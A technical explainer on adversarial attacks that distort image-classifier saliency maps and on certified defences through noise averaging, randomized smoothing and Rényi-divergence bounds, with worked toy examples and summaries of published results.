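# Saliency maps made robust by noise and voting: what the Rényi-divergence guarantees prove

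## Saliency maps, attacks on them and how robustness is measured

A saliency map scores every pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's prediction. Shown as a heat map, it is a common way to explain an image classifier. A doctor who gets the label "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion can first examine the part of the lesion that the map highlights. But an attacker can change the map without changing the label by altering the photograph too slightly for anyone to see. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) still describes such maps as highly non-robust and cites six papers from 2019 and 2020 on the problem.

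Some defences add random noise to many copies of the image, compute a map for each copy and combine the maps by averaging or by a vote. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) also bound how far the combined map can change. Their proof comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from people's data without exposing any one person's record.

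### How to compute and read a gradient map

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If that score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would measure that pixel's importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends this idea to deep networks by approximating the class score with a weighted sum around a particular image. The approximation is good only very close to that image, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues then take absolute values and, for a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values. A high value means that a small change to the pixel can change the class score a lot.

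Take an image of four grey pixels, *a* and *b* in the top row, *c* and *d* below, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose a toy network gives the class "cat" the score

S = max(3a + b, a + 3b) + 0.5c − 1.5d

and the image is a = 0.51, b = 0.50, c = 0.90, d = 0.10. The first branch of the maximum is the larger (2.03 against 2.01), so near this image the network behaves like 3a + b + 0.5c − 1.5d. The class score is 2.33, the derivatives are 3, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and the saliency map is (3, 1, 0.5, 1.5). Pixel *a* lights up. Pixel *c* is the brightest in the image and has the lowest score on the map, because the map records sensitivity and takes no account of brightness. The sign of *d* has gone too: darkening that pixel would make the network more confident of a cat, but the map shows only that *d* matters.

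### The attack

Lowering *a* by 0.01 and raising *b* by 0.01 makes the second branch take over. The class score is still 2.33, but the map becomes (1, 3, 0.5, 1.5), so the highlight moves to a neighbouring pixel without any change in the prediction. Real image classifiers contain many switches of this kind. Most of these switches are ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. The class score is therefore made of a great many flat pieces joined at edges, and an image may lie very near an edge.

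Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the search for such edges into an optimisation problem. Given an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise D(map(x), map(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x + δ) = label(x).

Here D measures how dissimilar two maps are, and ε caps the change at any one pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues first divide each map by its sum, so that the attacker gains nothing by dimming the whole map evenly. In their top-k attack, D is the negative of the new map's total score over the k pixels that scored highest in the original map. In the toy case with k = 1, the share of pixel *a* drops from 3/6 to 1/6.

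At each step, the attacker computes the derivative of D with respect to the image, moves every pixel slightly up or down according to the derivative's sign, and trims any change that exceeds ε. After 300 steps, the attacker picks the image with the largest D among those visited that still have the original label. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network the map is constant, so the derivative of D is zero and gives no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a similar smooth curve during the search, and the images they find also distort the original network's map. A variant of the attack moves the highlight to a chosen place. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck.

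Such a small change can be enough partly because images have many pixels. To a first approximation, the gradient changes by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a purely linear model, H is zero and the map cannot be attacked. Ghorbani and colleagues work out the case of a single curved unit, S = g(w·x), where each derivative changes by the fraction (w·δ)g″/g′. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the size of the image even if the weight vector has a fixed length. With equal weights and a vector of length one, the sum is 28 for a 28×28 grey image and 388 for a 224×224 colour image. The gradient can therefore change a lot, but a single unit cannot produce a new ranking of pixels, because all its derivatives change by the same fraction and the normalised map stays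 the same. Changing the ranking requires at least two units that weight the pixels differently, like the two branches of the toy score.

### Two sizes for one change

The attack's cap uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one value in the image. Much of the work on guarantees uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The toy attack has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.014, so the two hardly differ in that case.

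The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can give very different sizes for the same change to a photograph. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a standard size for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing each value by 8/256 of the brightness range gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03125 and an ℓ2 size of 0.03125 × √150,528, or about 12.1. With the same ℓ2 size, an attacker could instead turn a square of 7×7 pixels from black to white, which anybody would notice. But an ℓ2 change of size 1, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by only 0.0026, less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A guarantee that looks large in one norm may therefore be tiny in the other.

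### Counting the damage

The usual measure of damage is top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the maps (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 2). The two highest scores are in positions 2 and 3 in the first map, and in positions 1 and 3 in the second. The maps share one of their top two positions, so the overlap is 0.5.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) defends a measure based on ranks on the grounds that the absolute scores have little meaning. People nearly always view saliency maps after rescaling, and often after clipping the highest values so that more than a few pixels show up. However, the overlap between two maps' top k pixels depends heavily on k. For the toy maps (3, 1, 0.5, 1.5) and (1, 3, 0.5, 1.5), it is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. Order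 inside the top k does not count, so a pixel can fall from first place to k-th without changing the overlap. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) adds two measures that use the whole map. One is the share of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, which is one half for the toy maps, and the other is the cosine of the angle between the maps, which is 0.68.

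Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. Randomly changing every pixel by plus or minus 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, left an average overlap of less than 30% between the top 1,000 pixels of the maps before and after the change. Changes found by search reduced the overlap much further. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) report results for the same attack on photographs of flowers, again changing each pixel by at most 8. For a network with ordinary training, the average top-1,000 overlap was 6.72% for gradient maps and 8.12% for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

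Two unrelated rankings of the 16,384 pixels in a 128×128 flower image would share about 6.1% of their top 1,000 by chance, or 2.0% if each colour value has its own rank. Compared with this baseline, the attack leaves little or nothing of the original ranking. The test set was small, though, and the average covers only the 118 of its 136 images that the network classified correctly.

Two maps can look similar even when their overlap is low. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that random noise cut the overlap sharply but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Presumably many highlighted pixels had changed places with close neighbours, which a person hardly sees but which counts as a full loss in top-k overlap. How far the map's centre of mass moved agreed better with what they saw by eye. Later work mostly kept using top-k overlap anyway, and the proofs bound that measure.

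Levine and colleagues define robustness at an image as the smallest overlap that any permitted change can produce. An attack gives only an upper bound on this minimum, because a stronger attack might find a smaller overlap. For instance, Chen and colleagues retrained their flower network with a penalty on unstable maps, and the overlap under attack rose to 65.59%, but the overlap under a stronger attack is unknown. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a computed guarantee that holds for every permitted change.

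### Averaging over noise

The averaging that these certificates rely on began as a way to make maps look better. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wanted to reduce the speckle in gradient maps, where highlighted pixels lie scattered over the image for no visible reason. They suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To check, they plotted the derivatives for one pixel along a straight line between two images that a person cannot tell apart, and the values swung widely. Ghorbani and colleagues exploit much the same behaviour.

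Their remedy, SmoothGrad, takes T copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, computes a gradient map M for each and averages:

sampled map = (1/T) × [M(x + δ₁) + … + M(x + δ_T)].

As T grows, this sampled map approaches the smoothed map, which is the expected value over all possible noise. The base map is the map computed once, on the input without added noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the brightness range gave good pictures and that using more than about 50 copies changed little. Levine and colleagues point out that the original method averages the signed gradients and typically takes absolute values afterwards, so a derivative that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out.

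When noise of σ = 0.1 is added to the toy image, *a* is brighter than *b* in about 53% of the noisy copies before the attack and about 47% after it. The smoothed map blends the two branches in those proportions.

| Pixel | Base map before attack | Base map after attack | Smoothed map before attack | Smoothed map after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
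| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging cuts the change in the scores of *a* and *b* from 2 to about 0.11 and raises the top-2 overlap from one half to 1, but the top-ranked pixel still changes. Small changes in the scores can swap two nearly tied pixels, so any proof about ranks has to account for the gaps between scores as well as how far the scores can move.

Smilkov and colleagues offer no such proof and make no claim about attackers. Their evidence is a visual inspection of 200 images, in which they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients.

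### Robust, faithful, plausible

A map can be robust but worthless. For example, a program that ignores the network and always highlights the 1,000 pixels nearest the centre has a top-1,000 overlap of 100% under every attack. Chen and colleagues concede that a robust map need not be correct, but they hold that nobody can trust a model whose maps are brittle.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses, and the toy attack shows that a faithful map may not be robust. The cat score is three times as sensitive to *a* as to *b* before the change, and the reverse is true afterwards, so both base maps are right. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and that the network itself is fragile. The smoothed map, which makes *a* and *b* nearly equal, describes the neighbourhood of the image better than it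 describes the image itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls SmoothGrad's maps clearer but slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient.

Plausibility is agreement with what a person expects to see. If a network recognised gazelles by the dry grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass, and most viewers would call it a bad map. They would prefer a map that highlighted the animal, which would mislead them about the network. Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may be exactly what the network relies on. With no ground truth to compare against, they looked at whether the highlights fell on the object, which is a test of plausibility. A test of faithfulness has to involve the network itself, for example by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence drops, as Anani and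 colleagues do.

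## How a privacy definition became a robustness proof

Differential privacy requires a computation on a database to be random, with the probabilities of its results changing only a little when one person's record changes. A robust saliency map must similarly change only a little when an attacker slightly alters the image.

### One record in a database

Randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive yes-or-no questions, is a simple case. Each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4. A "yes" proves little, because people whose true answer is "no" also give that answer a quarter of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one person as from another.

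Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, states the general definition. Two databases D and D′ are adjacent if they differ in one person's contribution. A randomised computation f is ε-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S].

In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose someone fears that joining a medical database will raise their insurance premium. If S is the set of published results that would raise it, joining multiplies the probability of S by at most e^ε. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

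### Pixels in place of records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The usual definition of "adjacent" counts the records that differ. They instead call two images adjacent if the norm of their difference is at most L, because an attacker may alter every pixel slightly. They call a randomised classifier PixelDP if it is differentially private in this sense.

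A user of such a classifier wants one steady answer, so Lecuyer and colleagues take the expected value of its random scores. For a random score A between 0 and b, they prove that

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε × E[A(x′)] + bδ

for any adjacent images x and x′. The expected value of A(x) is the area under the curve of Pr[A(x) > t] as t runs from 0 to b. The privacy definition applies to the event "A exceeds t" at every t, so the curve for x is never higher than e^ε times the curve for x′, plus δ. Adding up these heights over a stretch of length b gives the inequality. If δ is above zero the limit b is essential, because a rare but enormous score could otherwise shift the average by any amount. Raw gradients have no such limit, and the certified methods for saliency maps first turn each map into bounded scores.

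Class scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the expected scores of the top two classes are 0.70 and 0.20, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. After any allowed change to the input, the top class still scores at least (0.70 − 0.05)/e^0.5 = 0.394, and the runner-up scores at most 0.20 × e^0.5 + 0.05 = 0.380, so the label cannot change. If the runner-up's expected score were 0.22, its upper limit would be 0.413 and the certificate would fail, although the label might still not change.

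For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added noise inside a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed the auto-encoder in front of Google's ready-made Inception-v3 classifier. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. For 59% of the test images, the prediction was correct and certified against ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.09. They knew of no earlier certified defence that worked on networks and datasets of this size. The certified changes are tiny, however. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an image, a change of 0.09 alters each value by less than a twentieth of one brightness step.

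Their guarantees for the ℓ∞ norm are weaker still. Earlier defences had certified robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. To match that, PixelDP would need an ℓ2 certificate of 2.8, which Lecuyer and colleagues say is an order of magnitude larger than they could certify.

### Rényi divergence

Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the original definition of differential privacy, which limits the ratio between two output probabilities to e^ε. For two bell curves with standard deviation σ, centred at 0 and μ, the ratio of their heights at a point x is exp((μ² − 2μx)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit towards one end of the line. No finite ε can bound this ratio everywhere, so Gaussian noise needs a looser definition with a second parameter, δ. Mironov objects that the same noise then satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and that any single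 pair leaves out much of how the noise behaves.

He replaces the worst ratio with an average. For two distributions P and Q and an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

The Rényi divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. A higher order α gives more weight to the results at which P exceeds Q by the largest factor. In the survey, suppose P is the distribution of written answers when the truth is "yes", and Q is the distribution when the truth is "no". The ratio P/Q is 3 for a written "yes" and 1/3 for a written "no". Under Q, these answers have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so the average squared ratio is 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 2.33. The divergence at order 2 is the logarithm of this average, 0.85 nats. It falls to 0.55 as α falls towards 1, and rises to 1.10, the ε of the original definition, as α grows without limit.

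A computation f has (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy if D_α(f(D)‖f(D′)) is at most ε for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′. Liu and colleagues apply this definition to saliency maps by calling two images adjacent if they are within distance L of each other in a chosen norm.

### Post-processing, addition and the Gaussian formula

The robustness proofs use three properties of Rényi divergence. One is post-processing, the rule that no computation g can increase the divergence:

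D_α(g(P)‖g(Q)) ≤ D_α(P‖Q).

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that processing results cannot increase the divergence between their distributions, which is called the "data processing inequality". A computation can merge different results into one, which averages the ratios of their probabilities under the two distributions and makes extreme ratios more moderate. Suppose P gives three results probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and Q gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The divergence of order 2 is 0.32 nats. Merging the first two results reduces it to 0.22, and merging the first and last instead reduces it to zero.

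In a smoothed saliency map, the random quantity is the noisy image, and g is everything applied to it afterwards, including the network, the gradient and any ranking of pixels. The rule holds for a network of any size, smoothness or design, provided that no step after the noise is added uses the clean image. Lecuyer and colleagues state this condition for networks in which some connections skip the noisy layer. The proof would also fail for a map that multiplied each noisy gradient by the clean pixel values. The class that the map explains is also determined separately from the noisy image, but the proof still holds because an attack on the map must leave the label unchanged.

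*Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states that the divergences of independent parts add up. The ratio P/Q for the whole is the product of the ratios for the parts, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Since the defender adds independent noise to every pixel value, the divergence can be calculated separately for each value and then added.

For one pixel value that the attacker shifts by μ, Mironov derives the divergence by completing a square. The product of the two bell curves, raised to the powers α and 1 − α, is another bell curve of the same width multiplied by the constant exp(α(α − 1)μ²/(2σ²)). The area under the new bell curve is 1, so only the constant remains. Taking its logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives αμ²/(2σ²). Added up over all the pixel values, the squared shifts become the squared ℓ2 size of the change, and the total is

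D_α = αL²/(2σ²).

This is why Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm. *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection* (2025) gives a version for groups of values with different noise levels. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) is a draft that puts the theory into a form a proof checker can verify. It likewise builds the many-dimensional case from one-dimensional ones.

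For the attack on the toy image, L² is 0.0002. With σ = 0.1 and α = 2, the divergence between the noisy images before and after the attack is 2 × 0.0002/(2 × 0.01) = 0.02 nats. The map depends only on whether *a* is brighter than *b*. The probability of that is 52.8% before the attack and 47.2% after it, and the divergence between the two resulting distributions is 0.013 nats. The post-processing property guarantees that this divergence cannot exceed 0.02 nats, whatever the formula for the class score.

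The bound is far weaker for a change that touches every pixel. Altering each value of a 224×224 colour image by 8/256 gives L² = 147. At the same noise level and order, the divergence is 14,700 nats, which is too large to rule out practically anything.

### Certifying a label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, turned these properties into a certificate for classifiers. Their method runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Li and colleagues work out the smallest divergence that could put a different label on top. The cheapest way to do so is to bring the top two labels level and rescale the others, which takes a divergence of at least

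−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = [(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2]^(1/(1−α)).

An attacker who changes the image by at most L in the ℓ2 norm shifts the distribution of noisy images by a Rényi divergence of at most αL²/(2σ²), where α is the order of the divergence. By the post-processing property, the distribution of labels shifts no further. If that bound is below the divergence needed for a tie, the attack cannot change the predicted label. The bound holds for every α, so the defender can choose the one that gives the largest L.

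Suppose the labels "cat", "dog" and "fox" come up in 70%, 20% and 10% of noisy copies. At α = 1.4, the nearest distribution in which "cat" and "dog" tie has them both at 43.7% and "fox" at 12.6%, at a Rényi divergence of 0.233 nats. Setting 1.4L²/(2σ²) equal to 0.233 gives a certified radius of 0.58σ, and no other order gives a larger one. PixelDP's rule certifies only 0.21σ for the same three probabilities, even with the best choice of ε and δ. In simulations, Li and colleagues also found that their bound was more than twice PixelDP's when the top two probabilities were far apart. Their bound is still smaller than the 0.68σ given by the exact rule for Gaussian noise, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved soon afterwards in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

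On MNIST, with σ = 0.7, Li and colleagues certified an accuracy of at least 51% under any attack of ℓ2 size below 1.4. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, an attack of that size changes each pixel by 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. Much of this accuracy came from training, in which they penalised the network for giving different outputs on clean and noisy copies of the same image. This widened the gap between p₁ and p₂. Lecuyer and colleagues report that a network trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy. The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well.

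Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to saliency maps, with the set of top k pixels in place of the winning label.

### Where the noise comes from

All the probabilities in these proofs refer to noise that the defender generates. The defender chooses the shape of the noise and its standard deviation σ, and centres it on whatever image arrives, attacked or not. An attacker who alters the image therefore moves the centre of the noise without changing its shape or σ.

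The proof does not depend on the distribution of real images, so it holds even for a picture of static. It does not assume that the image resembles the training data, or that photographs of skin lesions vary the way Gaussian noise does. Noisy brightness values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but clipping them to that range is also post-processing, so the divergence bound still holds.

The noise usually has to be much larger than the changes it guards against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small malicious one. The guarantee also depends on the noise being truly random. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the source of randomness has a better chance of passing off a fragile prediction as certified.

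### What the proof takes from privacy

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019) argue in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* that the two fields have the same theoretical basis, so results from one can be used in the other. Both compare the outputs of a randomised computation on two nearby inputs. The robustness proofs take only this comparison from differential privacy and do not guarantee anyone's privacy.

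A private survey has to keep the noise in its published answers because the noise hides the truth, whereas smoothing averages the noise away. If a defender published the results from T noisy copies of an image, their divergences would add up. For the toy attack at α = 2, each copy contributes at most 0.02 nats, so 50 copies contribute at most 1 nat. Each further copy would weaken whatever privacy the image had, but it would also bring the sampled map closer to the smoothed map, which is the one the proof covers. Lecuyer and colleagues say that their averaged scores are not differentially private and need not be.

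The training data get no protection either. The noise is added when the trained network makes a prediction, so it does not hide what the network memorised during training. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) explicitly notes this limit of PixelDP. Cohen and colleagues replaced the name PixelDP with "randomized smoothing" because their improved analysis does not involve differential privacy.

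### Explanations that really are private

Explanations can leak personal data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker find out whether a given record was in the training set. If the records are medical, membership alone may reveal an illness. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) presents algorithms that limit such leaks, both from the training data and from the separate set of records used to compute explanations. Here the database is again a set of records about people, and each answer normally uses up part of a privacy budget. The added randomness may also make the explanations less faithful to the model.

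A defender could also apply differential privacy to the explanation to hide the input. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that the explanation of the same input would then differ each time. This would be a defect for a doctor comparing two maps of the same lesion.

*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) randomises explanations to keep attackers from exploiting them. The setting is a cloud service that labels software as harmless or malicious, explains each label with a score for every feature of the file, and trains partly on files that users submit. An attacker can submit many files, add up the scores and learn which features count most strongly towards "harmless". The attacker then plants a combination of these features in harmless files that the service will train on. The retrained classifier associates the combination with harmless software, so it labels malware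 containing it as harmless.

XRand disturbs the ranking that this attack needs. It keeps each of the top k features in place with probability e^β/(e^β + τ − 1), where β sets how strongly it favours the true ranking. Otherwise it swaps the feature with one of the τ features ranked just below the top k, preferring swaps that do little harm to the explanation's fit with the model. With τ = 11, e^β = 10 and equally likely swaps, a feature stays put half the time and swaps with any given one of the 11 lower-ranked features 1 time in 22. The ratio of these probabilities is 11, so the privacy loss is ln 11, or about 2.4, per feature, and the losses add up over the top k. Stronger privacy means more swaps and a less accurate explanation. Nguyen and colleagues want to prevent an observer from telling which features are really in the top k, whereas a defender of saliency maps wants the top k pixels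 to stay recognisable under attack.

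## Averaging maps after reducing them to zeros and ones

Levine and colleagues derived the first certificate for the top pixels of a saliency map in 2019, using an exact rule for Gaussian noise rather than Rényi divergence. Anani and colleagues, who later adapted the method to certify single pixels, credit them with the first guarantee of this kind. Liu and colleagues use the method as the baseline for their own.

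### Counting how often a pixel makes the cut

Levine and colleagues propose Sparsified SmoothGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad that reduces each noisy map to zeros and ones before averaging. For each noisy copy of the image, the method ranks the pixels by absolute gradient, then gives the top fraction τ a vote of 1 and the rest 0. The sampled map is the average of these votes. With τ = 0.1, a score of 0.7 means that the pixel was in the top tenth in 70% of the copies. In the smoothed map, each score is the probability that the pixel ranks in the top fraction τ under random noise.

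For the toy network with σ = 0.1 and τ = 1/2, two of the four pixels get a 1 in each copy. Pixel *d* always gets a 1, *c* never does, and *a* and *b* do with probabilities of 52.8% and 47.2%, so the smoothed map is (0.53, 0.47, 0, 1). Pixel *d* ranks first, although plain averaging put it third. A pixel's score depends on how often it reaches the top half, not on how far above the cut-off it lies. With τ = 1/4, *d* never gets a 1 and its score drops to 0, so the choice of τ can change the map a great deal.

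### An exact limit on how far a score can move

Suppose a pixel has the score p, and an attacker may change the image by at most ρ in the ℓ2 norm. The pixel is set to one in some region of the space of noisy images. The shape of that region depends on the network, so a proof that holds for every network must cover the worst region with probability p. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. The attacker moves the centre of the noise directly away from this half-space.

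Only the distance along that one direction matters, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For example, Φ(1) = 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) = 1. The boundary of the half-space lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the noise, and the attack reduces this number by ρ/σ. The score therefore cannot fall below

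Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ).

By the same argument in the other direction, the score cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ). If we apply Φ⁻¹ to the scores, each one changes by at most ρ/σ.

Cohen and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no outcomes. Levine and colleagues extended it to any score h between 0 and 1 by replacing the score with a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability h. The toss has expected value h, and the earlier proof already covers random outcomes.

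Salman, Yang and colleagues obtain the same limit using derivatives in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). When the average equals p, its slope in any direction is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule, Φ⁻¹ of the average has a slope of at most 1/σ.

They also prove a simpler limit, that no average can move by more than 0.80ρ/σ, whatever its value. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, that allows a change of 0.12. Under the exact rule, a score of 0.50 can rise to 0.56, but a score of 0.01 can rise only to 0.015. This difference matters for saliency maps because most of their scores are low. With τ = 0.1, the average score across all pixels is 0.1.

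For a classifier, the winning label may lose ρ/σ on the converted scale while the runner-up gains as much. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

which gives the 0.68σ mentioned earlier for probabilities of 70% and 20%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. For any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its label. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, they certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes of ℓ2 size below 0.5. Accuracy without an attack was 67%. Raising σ to 1 allowed a radius of 3, but only 12% of images then had a certified correct label, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

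The same reasoning applies to two pixels *i* and *j* with scores hᵢ and hⱼ. Pixel *i* stays at least level with pixel *j* under every allowed change if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ hⱼ.

Only one label can win in each noisy copy, but more than one pixel can get a vote of 1. This difference doesn't affect the proof, which bounds each score separately.

In the toy network, the converted scores of *a* and *b* are 0.071 and −0.071. With σ = 0.1, the rule guarantees that *a* stays ranked above *b* for changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.0071. The smallest change that makes the two pixels equally bright lowers *a* by 0.005 and raises *b* by 0.005, and its ℓ2 size is also 0.0071. The certificate is exact here because "*a* is brighter than *b*" describes a half-space. In a deep network, the region in which a pixel is set to one is unlikely to have a flat boundary, so the true radius is probably larger than the certified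 one.

### From pairs of pixels to top-k overlap

Let h[r] be the score of the pixel ranked r-th in the map. Levine and colleagues certify that at least *i* of the top k pixels will stay in the top k if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h[2k − i].

They look for the largest *i* that passes this test. For example, eight pixels might have scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, with k = 4 and 2ρ/σ = 0.3. For *i* = 3, the test compares the third pixel with the fifth. The left-hand side is 0.59, which exceeds 0.45, so at least three of the top four pixels will stay in the top four.

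The original top three pixels all stay above every pixel from rank five down. If one of those lower pixels enters the top four, the original top three still rank above it and so are in the new top four as well. At least three of the original four therefore stay.

A certificate for all four would require the fourth pixel's score to exceed itself by a margin, which is impossible unless the score is exactly 0 or 1. The proof would also work with h[2k − i + 1] on the right-hand side, so the published test is one rank stricter than necessary. The difference hardly matters for large k. In the ImageNet tests, k is a fifth of the 150,528 colour values, or about 30,106. Certifying half of the overlap requires a large enough gap between the values ranked 15,053 and 45,159. Near-ties around the cut-off make the exact membership of the top k unpredictable, but they do not prevent such a certificate.

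### The price of not knowing the probabilities

A defender cannot compute the smoothed scores exactly and has to estimate them from T noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the probability that one sampled score is off by c or more to 2exp(−2Tc²). The certificate needs all n scores to be accurate at the same time, so Levine and colleagues multiply this probability by n. Setting the result to 5% gives

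c = √(ln(2n/0.05)/(2T)).

For n = 150,528 the logarithm is 15.6. With 50 copies, c = √(15.6/100) = 0.395, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, c = √(15.6/16,384) = 0.031. Even for a single pixel, 50 copies would leave an error of 0.19, so the large number of pixels is only part of the problem. The error is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

The error counts twice, because the score of pixel *i* may be too high and the score of pixel *j* too low. With 50 copies, a certificate requires the two sampled scores to differ by at least 0.79, even if the attacker changes almost nothing. That makes 50 copies far too few for a useful certificate, although Smilkov and colleagues found them enough for a good picture. The table shows the highest score a rival may have if pixel *i* is to stay ahead, for ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2.

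| Score of pixel *i* | Exact scores | 8,192 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.76 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.006 | none |

For low scores, sampling error weakens the guarantee more than the attack does. Even with 8,192 copies, the method cannot certify that a pixel with a sampled score below 0.062 will stay ahead of any other pixel.

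The 95% refers to the defender's random draws and involves no assumption about the attacker. The certificate compares the sampled map of the original image with the smoothed map of the attacked image. But anyone who computes a map of the attacked image gets another sampled map, with its own error.

### Why plain averages give empty bounds

The proof requires scores between 0 and 1, so Levine and colleagues first divided the absolute gradients in each noisy map by the largest one. Even with 8,192 copies, the certificates for this scaled version of SmoothGrad guaranteed almost no overlap. They also tried Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, but its best certificate guaranteed an overlap of only 0.00023, or about seven of the top 30,106 values.

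A few very large gradients are the likely cause. Suppose that in a typical noisy copy the largest gradient is 50, a highlighted pixel's is 2 and a background pixel's is 0.5. After division by 50, the highlighted pixel scores 0.04 and the background pixel 0.01. The gap of 0.03 is less than half of what is needed to allow for sampling error alone. If the highlighted pixel is above the cutoff in every copy and the background pixel never is, averaging zeros and ones instead widens the gap to 1.

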